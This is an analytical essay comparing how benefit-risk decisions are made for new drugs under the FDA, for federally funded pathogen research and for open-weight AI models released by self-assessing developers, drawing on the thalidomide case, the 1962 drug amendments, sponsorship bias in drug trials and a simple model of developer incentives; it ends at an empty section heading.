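# Independent regulators and self-assessing developers as judges of benefit and risk

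## Three arrangements for weighing benefits against risks

A benefit-risk decision determines whether a product or research project may go ahead, given the good it could do and the harm it could cause. In the United States, different parties make this decision for new medicines, for experiments on dangerous viruses and for powerful AI models.

A company may not sell a new drug until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company runs the clinical trials and submits the results to the agency, which makes the decision. A virologist who needs a federal grant to alter a virus sends a proposal to the agency that would fund the work. Under a July 2026 policy, a separate panel reviews the riskiest proposals and advises the funding agency, which still decides. An AI company that is about to publish a model does not apply to anyone for approval. Its own staff test the model, and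 its own managers review the results and decide whether to publish it.

A drug's *sponsor* is the company that develops it, runs its trials and applies for approval. The sponsor works under *approval regulation*, which forbids a product until an agency has licensed it based on required tests. Since 1962, those tests have had to show that the drug works. An AI company practises *self-assessment*, which means that the company that wants to release the product also decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some administration officials had likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the executive order issued in June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licence.

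Grant review fits neither definition well. A sponsor cannot lawfully sell a drug the FDA has rejected, but a virologist whose grant application is rejected may still be free to do the experiment if she finds the money elsewhere. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes its review a condition of federal funding. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow the same procedure, with a warning that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for it. According to its first footnote, stopping the most dangerous work nationwide would require a new statute.

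A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published them for download, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish this from "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and customers send their questions over the internet, so it can watch for abuse and cut a user off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. Users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

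The same loss of control benefits other people. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that users who run a model on local hardware keep sensitive data private and can continue using the same version. Publication can make a model usable by a few well-funded laboratories or by nearly everybody, depending on the hardware it needs. *Beyond Release* estimates that running the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models took at least $200,000 worth of processors, while small models distilled from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on a personal computer.

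### What the decision compares

*Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, of what AI oversight could borrow from the FDA, defines the two things a medical regulator assesses. Efficacy is "the probability of benefit to individuals in a defined population" from a technology that doctors apply to a given medical problem. Safety is a judgement that the risk is acceptable, so a trial cannot establish it just by counting injuries. A trial may show that a drug makes one patient in five violently sick, but somebody must still judge whether that is acceptable, and the answer depends on whether the drug treats leukaemia or hay fever.

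An open-weight model has no defined population and no given problem, so its benefits are hard to state, let alone measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they used related figures, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output. They also note that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, but they don't treat this as evidence of safety. That seems right for a technology whose capabilities keep rising, but it leaves whoever must decide with rather little evidence about either benefits or risks.

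Much of the argument about harm depends on *marginal risk*, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If ten free models can already draft a convincing scam email, an eleventh adds almost nothing, even if it is very good at scams. If no existing tool can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen and the new model can, nearly all of that risk is marginal. Drug trials measure a comparable difference by experiment, comparing a group that takes the drug with one that takes a placebo or the standard treatment. Nobody can compare the world after a model's weights are published with the same world without them, so estimates of marginal risk depend on tests and on somebody's choice of baseline. A model may look dangerous when compared with a search engine but harmless when compared with last month's best open model.

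### Six tasks

Distinguishing these arrangements requires asking who fills each of six roles, not only who makes the decision. Someone sets the standard by saying in advance what would count as good enough, such as the outcomes a trial must show or the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to publish. Someone produces the evidence, and someone, perhaps the same people, checks it. Someone then makes the decision, and someone watches afterwards for harms that the tests missed. Finally, someone bears the loss if the decision was wrong, and these people have often had no part in the other five roles.

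In the United States in late 2026 the tasks fall as follows.

| Task | New drug | Federally funded pathogen research | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The FDA, under statute; it agrees each trial's target outcomes with the sponsor | The federal government, in the July 2026 policy and the agencies' guidance | The developer, in its own safety framework if it has one |
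| Producing the evidence | The sponsor | The researcher, with a review committee at her own institution | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Checking the evidence | The FDA, which can inspect the sponsor's data and systems | The funding agency and an independent third-party review body | The developer's staff, and any outside testers it admits |
| Deciding | The FDA | The funding agency, after the review body's recommendation | The developer |
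| Monitoring afterwards | The sponsor, which must report harms, and the FDA | The institution's committee, at least once a year; the funder approves changes to the safety plan | Whoever happens to look; the developer cannot see what private copies do |
| Bearing the loss | Patients, whether a bad drug harms them or they go without a good one; the sponsor's investors | The public, through an outbreak or a missing countermeasure; the researcher, if the project stops | Victims of misuse; people who would have gained from a model that stays closed; the developer, to an uncertain extent |

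The evidence behind the columns is uneven. The drug column follows an Ada Lovelace Institute account that combines and simplifies the rules for drugs and medical devices, and focuses mostly on the riskiest devices. The account is a fair guide to who does what, but it is not reliable on the detailed rules.

The pathogen column describes the procedure as written in the policy. A single federal panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), reads proposals for *potential dangerous gain-of-function research*, which is research that could make a biological agent more dangerous and cause serious harm to society. The policy bars federal funding for any work that meets the full definition of dangerous, so the panel must ensure that borderline projects stay outside that definition. The procedure had not yet started at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major federal funder of medical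 research. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all such projects on hold pending the agency's own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the pause in November.

For AI, the entry "if it has one" is there because Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that some developers had detailed safety frameworks, others had no structured framework, and there was no common standard for when to publish weights. The entry on losses is vague because the law was unclear. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute was asking governments to clarify who in the chain from developer to user is liable when a model causes harm.

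The three arrangements also differ in what can be done once monitoring finds a problem, which the monitoring row does not show. The FDA can act against a drug already on sale if reports of injuries come in. The July policy requires a researcher to halt an experiment that turns out more dangerous than expected and, if it may have crossed into the prohibited category, to tell the funder within 24 hours. If someone discovers a dangerous capability in an open-weight model six months after publication, they can warn people and the developer can think harder about its next model, but the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

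### Where the interested party keeps a hand in

The party that gains if the answer is yes appears in every column of the table, so the columns do not form a scale from independent judgement on the left to self-judgement on the right.

Drug sponsors produce the evidence on which the FDA judges them. Before a trial begins, they also help to choose its *endpoints*, the outcomes it will measure, in talks with the agency. Mandatory fees from the companies that the FDA oversees supplied around half of its budget of roughly $8 billion in 2023. But the FDA makes the final decision, and it can demand trial results and patient data. It also controls what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls approval gates, which are points, such as the start of human trials or the start of sales, that a company cannot pass until the agency finds the evidence sufficient.

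The virologist plays a larger part in judging her own project. She makes the first judgement herself, by declaring in writing whether the project could fall into the risky category. If it could, she and a committee at her university write the risk-benefit assessment that the federal panel will read. The policy requires committee members to have no conflict of interest with the research, but the university that hopes for the grant also sets up the committee. As a check, funding agencies must look for risky projects that researchers failed to flag, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the "not risky" declarations each year.

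AI developers let outside organisations, called *third-party evaluators*, test their models or review the developers' tests. Some governments run one, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under the American order of June 2026, in which a developer may give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them. Outside testers may well find things that the developer's staff missed, but they have access only because the developer agreed to it, and the developer can publish the model's weights whatever they find.

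The arrangements differ in which tasks they take away from the interested party, a difference that the labels "independent" and "self-assessed" only partly capture. In drug regulation, the sponsor generates the data, but the regulator checks it and makes the decision. Under the pathogen policy, the researcher's side remains responsible for most of the evidence and the yearly monitoring, while the decision goes to an agency that may have its own reasons for wanting the research done. An AI developer that publishes weights keeps whichever tasks it chooses. The division of these tasks matters because the interested party does not bear the whole loss in any of the three cases.

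Five terms describe what changes when a task moves from one party to another. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive; the FDA places it on the company. A *conflict of interest* is a stake in the outcome that could sway the judgement of the party who decides. *Evidentiary asymmetry* exists when the party with that stake also holds evidence that the others cannot see or check. A reviewer has *independence* to the extent that the interested party does not control the reviewer's money, members or findings. It has *authority to refuse* if its refusal stops the project, and it can have this authority without independence, or independence without this authority.

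An agency with both can still get the answer wrong. A *false approval* lets through a product whose harms exceed its benefits, and a *false refusal* blocks one whose benefits exceed its harms. Microbiologists already fear false refusals under the pathogen policy. Their professional society, ASM, warned in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Another consideration is *enforceability*, or whether a refusal holds once issued. A sponsor whose drug the FDA rejects cannot avoid the decision by going to a more lenient US agency. But Özcan and colleagues observe that with open weights, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes such a model after minimal evaluation.

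## The burden of proof and the 1962 drug amendments

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is missing or unclear. If a large, careful trial shows that a drug cures most patients and harms almost none, any fair judge will let the company sell it, whoever had to prove the case. But often nobody has run a trial, or the trial was too small to settle the question, and someone must still decide whether the drug may be sold. On the same evidence, the drug stays off the market if the burden rests on the company and goes on sale if it rests on the government.

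The law needs one default for when evidence is missing and another for when the agency doesn't answer, perhaps because the reviewer is ill or overloaded. Under American drug law from 1938, missing evidence of safety counted against the company, but the company could sell its drug if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, Congress required the agency to approve a drug before a company could sell it, and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

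### Sixty days to object

Before 1938 a company could lawfully sell a drug that nobody had tested. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an anti-infective drug dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* reports that it killed over 100 people, many of them children. The agency's historian John Swann says in an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the firm had checked the taste and the colour. A basic search of the literature would have revealed the danger.

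The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to file an application before selling a new drug, with full reports of their safety investigations. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, or if the results showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. But an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the agency postponed it, which it could do only until the 180th day. To block the drug after that, officials had to give notice, offer the company a hearing and issue an order of refusal.

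In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. Companies were already selling it in over 40 countries, by Swann's count, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She thought the clinical reports read more like testimonials than evidence. She also found no data on long-term toxicity, which she considered necessary given how people use sedatives. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended.

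Merrell went to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues backed her. Early in 1961 she learned of a report in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve disorder. Her wartime work had involved drugs that cross the placenta, so she then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced a wave of severe limb defects in newborns to the drug. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The FDA historian estimates that thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

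Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she returned the application. She stopped the drug because the file had too little evidence of safety, although nothing in it was unfavorable, and she could do so because the 1938 Act already put the burden of showing safety on the company. The application was filed in September 1960, so an ordinary postponement would have run out after 180 days, in March 1961, months before anyone published the link with birth defects. The application stayed open for another year, evidently because the time limit did not run while the file was incomplete. If a more trusting reviewer had let the first 60 days pass, Merrell could have sold thalidomide across the country without anyone's approval.

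Thalidomide also harmed some American families. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies supplied to qualified experts for investigation, and Merrell used the exemption freely. Over 1,000 doctors received thalidomide, though FDA officials thought a few dozen clinicians were studying it. The doctors gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. Swann counts about 17 American newborns with thalidomide injuries, about ten from the supposed investigation and the others from pills that parents had brought in from abroad.

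### What Congress changed

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug prices since 1959. His bill was struggling when he and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. The idea of requiring proof of effectiveness was older than the scandal. In *Theodore Ellenbogen* (National Library of Medicine, 1974), an interview with the government lawyer who drafted the health department's drug bills, Ellenbogen recalled that the department had been considering such changes before Kefauver proposed any. But his interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, thought Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide.

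Congress passed the requirement for proof of effectiveness because of the thalidomide scandal, but that requirement alone would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The drug seemed to work well as a sedative. It was a disaster because it harmed the foetus, and the 1938 Act already covered safety.

The US Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) replaced the automatic clearance of new drugs with a requirement for FDA approval. The FDA had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it. The company then had 30 days to request the hearing, which had to begin within another 90 days unless both sides agreed otherwise. These deadlines still put pressure on the agency to act, but a drug could no longer go on sale because the agency missed one. Slow reviews, which had previously risked letting bad drugs reach patients,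 now held up the company and any patients who needed a good drug.

Congress also told the agency to refuse any drug that lacked *substantial evidence* of the effect claimed on its label. The Act defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from those investigations that the drug will do what its label claims under the labeled conditions of use. The controls keep investigators from crediting the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

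The standard is strict about the kind of evidence but fairly lenient about how many experts it must persuade. Judge Russell recounts in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) that the Senate committee had considered a "preponderant evidence" test, which would have required most experts to accept a claim. The committee chose milder wording because it expected responsible experts to disagree and did not want disagreement alone to defeat a claim. A company with one sound body of trials could therefore win approval despite many sceptics, but doctors' support could not make up for the lack of a controlled trial.

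The burden of proof also shifted for drugs already on sale. Under the 1938 Act, the government could suspend a drug if new evidence showed that it was unsafe or the application contained an untrue statement. The 1962 amendments let the government withdraw approval if new evidence, read together with the old, meant that the drug was no longer *shown to be safe*, or that substantial evidence of its effect was lacking. The government could now withdraw a drug because of doubt about its safety, without proof of danger. If a drug posed an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary could suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

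To use these powers, the agency had to learn of problems with drugs, so the Act required companies to keep records of clinical experience with their drugs, report it to the government and let officials copy and verify the records. In *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account of the amendments, Clarke describes this as a duty to record adverse events and report them promptly. Congress also tightened the exemption that Merrell had used. It authorised rules requiring companies to submit reports of animal and other preclinical tests before trying a drug on people, and to obtain signed promises from investigators to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on. Investigators had to seek patients' consent unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

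### Seven claims in ten

The new law also applied to older drugs, whose makers had never had to prove effectiveness. The FDA's *Part III*, a history of the 1938 Act, counts 13,000 new drug applications by 1962. According to the US Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973), 9,457 applications had taken effect, and about 4,000 of the drugs they covered were still on the market. Congress treated all these drugs as approved and gave their makers two years to produce substantial evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could begin to withdraw approvals.

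The FDA turned to the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council, which set up expert panels to review the drugs by class. The FDA invited manufacturers to send the panels their best data. The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims and found that 70 per cent lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs, about one in nine, had support for every use their makers claimed.

The panels assessed whether anybody had shown that a drug worked for a given purpose, so the 70 per cent figure does not prove that those claims were false. Some of the drugs that failed may have worked, and some that passed for one use had been through a better trial for it. But the figure is good evidence that companies often do not produce proof of effectiveness when the law does not require it, since most claims still had no adequate trial behind them after as much as 24 years on sale.

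Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, a drug company, applied in the early 1950s to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support the claims of effectiveness, but let the application take effect because the 1938 Act allowed it to judge only safety. When the FDA later called for evidence of effectiveness, Hynson sent a list of published references, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel rated the drug "possibly effective" but found the documentation inadequate. The company sent more, but the FDA refused it a hearing and withdrew the approval.

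The Act promised a hearing, so whether the FDA could refuse one was a serious question. The agency's regulations required a well-controlled investigation to have, among other things, a plan, a sound way of choosing subjects, steps to reduce bias and a comparison with a control. A company that could not point to any such study would get no hearing. In the appeals court, Russell sided with Hynson. He noted that no qualified expert had called Lutrexin ineffective and that the agency's former medical director had described the studies as well controlled. He thought the FDA's criticisms of the studies raised questions that should be settled at a hearing.

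The Supreme Court upheld the evidence standard and the FDA's right to deny a hearing to a company that offered no evidence meeting it. Justice Douglas wrote that the congressional hearings behind the 1962 Act had shown that physicians' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Hynson still won its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its studies were good enough to deserve one. In a companion case, *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the Court said that without the right to deny hearings, the FDA might have had to hold between 1,000 and 3,500 of them, each probably lasting weeks.

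Other companies had less evidence. According to *Cooper Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner, Federal Food and Drug Administration*, the maker of Protamide spent two years discussing with the agency how to show that the drug worked, but added no evidence. The FDA withdrew the approval in August 1972. A seller of citrus bioflavonoid products, whose case also reached the Supreme Court, submitted no well-controlled studies and lost its approvals too. In both cases, the agency could withdraw approval without showing that the products were ineffective.

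These cases continued into the 1970s, although the two-year grace period had ended in 1964. Lutrexin's maker was still waiting for its hearing two decades after the drug went on sale. Shifting the burden of proof to a company takes much longer once its product is on sale, because the company keeps earning income during the dispute and has a strong incentive to prolong it.

### The path to approval today

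The US Code's *New drugs* section still forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. A sponsor first runs laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing in people. Trials may start 30 days later unless the agency puts them on hold, so the sponsor still doesn't need explicit approval at this early stage. Investigators usually begin by looking for obvious harms in a small group of volunteers and later run controlled comparisons in hundreds or thousands of patients.

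The sponsor then files its application, with full reports of the investigations. FDA staff review it, and the agency may consult a committee of outside experts, a practice that took its present form after 1962. The FDA either approves the drug or tells the sponsor what the application lacks. A sponsor that thinks the agency is wrong can ask for a hearing and, if it loses, go to a federal appeals court.

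The 1962 definition of substantial evidence refers to "investigations", in the plural, but does not specify a number. For decades the FDA usually asked for at least two adequate trials. Since 1997 the statute has expressly allowed it to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. According to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, the 21st Century Cures Act later loosened the requirements by allowing the agency to accept observational studies in some circumstances. In these studies, researchers watch what happens to patients without assigning their treatment. These changes reduce how much evidence a sponsor needs, but the sponsor must still provide evidence before it can sell a drug.

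### Ten untested products

Suppose ten companies each have a new product. Seven of the products are useful and three are harmful, but nobody can tell which are which without a trial. The table shows the outcome under the pre-1938, 1938 and 1962 rules. For the 1938 rule, suppose also that the agency reviews six of the ten files before the deadline, including those for two of the harmful products, and objects to all six for lack of evidence.

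| Default rule | Useful products on sale | Harmful products on sale | Useful products kept off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale allowed until someone proves harm | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Sale allowed unless the agency objects in time | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No sale until the agency approves; nobody runs trials | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No sale until the agency approves; eight companies run trials | 5 | 0 | 2 |

If nobody runs trials, the 1962 rule prevents all three false approvals but causes seven false refusals. Whether this is better than free sale depends on how bad the harmful products are. If each useful product has a value of 1 and each harmful one has a value of −*H*, free sale is worth 7 − 3*H* and a complete block is worth 0. The block is therefore better only if *H* is more than 2⅓. Blocking untested products would be a poor rule for shampoo but a reasonable one for a drug that might cripple thousands of children.

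In the last row, eight companies expect enough sales to pay for a trial. The trials expose the three harmful products, and the five useful ones reach the market. The other two companies give up because their markets are too small, and in this example both of their products are useful. If each trial costs an eighth of what a useful product is worth, the result is 5 − 1 = 4. This is better than free sale whenever *H* is more than 1, so requiring trials is now worthwhile if a harmful product does more damage than a useful one does good.

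The example favors the gate by assuming that trials never err, that waiting for them has no downside, and that harmful products stay on sale forever under the free rule. In practice, somebody often notices the harm and the seller stops.

### Does a gate create evidence?

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the trials, which companies run because they cannot sell their drugs otherwise. The AI Now Institute counts this among the main lessons of drug regulation. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Without required approval before sale, a company has little reason to test a product it is already selling, because a bad result could end all its sales and a good one may add only a few.

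The history supports this, because the 1938 Act required companies to submit evidence of safety but not of effectiveness. Applications under that Act ran to about 30 volumes each, in a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and the Supreme Court mentions some of 400 volumes. Yet when the panels later looked for proof of effectiveness, they mostly did not find it. The comparison is rough. A long application could consist of testimonials, as Kelsey's experience suggests, and controlled trials were becoming more common in medicine anyway, so not every later trial was due to the 1962 Act.

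The main objection to requiring approval before sale is that it also deters products worth having. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of AI licensing, who call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation, and it concedes that the hurdles of drug regulation reduce competition between firms. The deterrent effect is real, and it removed two useful products in the example. A company will not pay for a trial that costs more than it expects to earn, even if patients would gain far more than the trial costs. The problem is worst where the market is small, or where rivals could copy the product once it has been proved to work.

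The review of the old drugs does not show how often this happens. A regulator that requires proof gets evidence about the products companies choose to submit, but almost none about those they abandon. When the maker of Protamide offered no new trials in two years, it may have suspected that the drug would fail or thought that an ageing product could not repay the expense. The agency's decision was the same either way, and nobody learned whether patients had lost anything. Economists have tried to estimate such losses from the delay in drugs reaching patients, but the objection is serious even without an estimate.

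The argument also depends on having a definite claim to test. Substantial evidence concerns the effect claimed on a drug's label, under the conditions described there. A general-purpose AI model has no such label. For this reason, the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as a tool for reading X-rays, better than the underlying model, whose full range of uses nobody knows in advance. It still wants developers to explain a system's benefits, and complains that AI policy has focused on harm and seldom requires proof that a product works.

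### The default for AI

Where no law requires prior permission, a developer can release an AI model without evidence that it is safe. It may publish the weights even if it never tested whether the model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, or if its tests were inconclusive. Anyone who objects must find evidence of harm, usually after the release. According to the AI Now Institute, that work falls to journalists, outside researchers and whistleblowers, whose findings may or may not prompt an underfunded agency to investigate.

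This default also affects what developers find out. A drug sponsor can't sell its drug without running trials, but an AI developer can skip a difficult safety test and still publish on schedule. If it runs the test and gets an alarming result, it has a problem it could have avoided by skipping the test. Many developers run such tests anyway, because they worry about the answer or about their reputation. They also decide how thoroughly to test and what to do when the result is unclear.

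## Conflicts of interest in the party that judges

An AI developer that judges its own test results also stands to gain if it decides to release the model.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway a decision-maker's judgement. It comes from her position, so it exists before she decides anything and remains even if her decision is right. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict even if she would give him the same sentence an unrelated judge would.

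A developer can have a conflict of interest without being dishonest, because it may believe everything it writes rather than knowingly lying about a dangerous model. Bias doesn't require a stake in the outcome either, since an engineer may be too optimistic about all software, including her competitors'. Lack of expertise is a separate problem. A panel of retired judges may have nothing to gain from a model's release and still not know how to test whether it could help someone make a virus.

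Optimism, lack of expertise and conflicts of interest need different remedies. A more sceptical colleague can correct an engineer's optimism, and a panel can hire experts. Neither helps much with a conflict of interest if the colleague owns the same shares or the experts want the same contract. To remove the conflict, either someone else must decide or the decider must give up the stake.

The judging party's conflict of interest is often financial, as when a company earns more if it releases a product. The conflict is institutional when the organisation's programme or prestige depends on the judgment. An agency that reviews the research it funds may have this conflict even if none of its officials earns anything from a project. A competitive conflict arises when waiting would let a rival get ahead. It can affect even people who don't care about profit, if they believe the world is safer with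 their own company ahead.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bars organisations that review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be relatives or partners of anyone who works there. But the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on those reports, and no one on Anthropic's payroll could meet the standard for reviewers.

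### Shares of the benefit and the harm

Suppose releasing a model would bring society benefits worth 100, with a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 10,000. The expected harm is 300, so society loses 200 on average. The developer keeps 20 per cent of the benefit, or 20, as revenue, and its users get the rest. It bears 2 per cent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, an expected cost of 6. On average, the developer therefore gains 14 from a release that costs society 200.

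More generally, let *B* be the benefit, *H* the harm and *p* the probability of harm. If the developer's shares of the benefit and the harm are *b* and *h*, the developer gains from release whenever *bB* > *hpH*, or *p* < (*b*/*h*)(*B*/*H*). Society gains only when *p* < *B*/*H*, which is 1 per cent here. Because the developer's share of the benefit is ten times its share of the harm, it gains whenever *p* is below 10 per cent.

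| Probability of disaster | Society's expected gain | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +50 | +19 |
| 3% | −200 | +14 |
| 8% | −700 | +4 |
| 12% | −1,100 | −4 |

A selfish developer makes the right decision about very safe and very dangerous models, but the wrong one when the risk is between 1 and 10 per cent. The problem is the imbalance between its shares of the benefit and the harm, since a developer with 5 per cent of each would decide exactly as society would wish. An official who gets the blame for disasters but no credit for useful products has the opposite imbalance and may refuse too many models.

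The numbers in the example are invented, and the assumption of pure selfishness is unfair to most people who run AI companies. Everyone other than the developer loses 214 in total. If the developer gave other people's gains and losses 7 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it would not release the model.

That encouraging result assumes that the developer knows the probability is 3 per cent. In practice, the developer has to estimate the probability from tests it designed. A developer that gives other people 10 per cent of the weight it gives itself would withhold the model at 3 per cent but release it at 2 per cent, and few tests of an AI model can distinguish these probabilities. A fairly decent developer can therefore still make the wrong decision if its stake makes it slightly too hopeful about the evidence.

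### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how a stake in the result affects findings, because companies pay for some trials and public bodies or charities pay for others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

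The table gives risk ratios, which show how often something occurred in company-sponsored studies relative to the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy result favours the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Harms result favours the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
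| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this result and low for conclusions.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the companies had simply run worse trials. Company-sponsored studies did no worse on assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of patients, or avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard quality checks do not explain.

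A company can influence a trial's result without breaking any of the rules those checks cover. It might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or measure an outcome on which its drug is likely to look good. Another possible explanation is that companies pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which could produce more favourable results without any bias. This does less to explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less often, since a promising drug gives nobody a reason to overstate the data. However, that finding is based on only six papers, and its confidence interval comes close to 1.

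*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* suggests that the pattern has continued. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and about 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Every trial in this comparison had some industry funding, so the comparison cannot show what fully independent researchers would have found.

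Readers often cannot tell how much influence a sponsor had. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Of the 95 with declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the article.

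These studies show that a stake in the outcome can be associated with more favourable findings even among trained researchers who follow an agreed method, and that a checklist may not reveal why. This is a reason to doubt that an AI developer can deal with its conflict of interest just by following good testing procedures. But the figure of 1.27 should not be applied to AI, because AI has no comparable body of independent tests, and the drug studies measured mainly whether products worked, while AI safety tests look for harm. The Cochrane result on harm was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

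The incentives also differ somewhat. An AI developer may benefit from announcing that its model is alarmingly capable, while a drug company gains nothing from announcing a side effect. But an AI developer's interpretation of its own evidence is usually final, whereas the FDA can reject a drug company's interpretation.

### Pressures inside an AI company

Developers face strong financial pressure to keep releasing models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi on Anthropic's conduct, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. A company with bills that large needs new products to pay them, so each month of delay is expensive. Anthropic also recently sold shares to the public, which gives it outside investors who expect growth.

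In a self-assessment, the people who assess the risks work for the developer being assessed. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, which goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews part of the assessment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

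Many of a developer's safety staff may well be more worried than anyone outside the company, and they know where the problems are. Anthropic gives its staff some protection. It must show the full risk report to at least 200 employees, accept anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and avoid contracts that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. This makes it harder for managers to hide a danger, but a worried employee still cannot stop a release that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved.

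The desire to stay ahead can also be sincere. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument may be right, but it also supports what his employer would want to do anyway, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

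### Safeguards that depend on competitors

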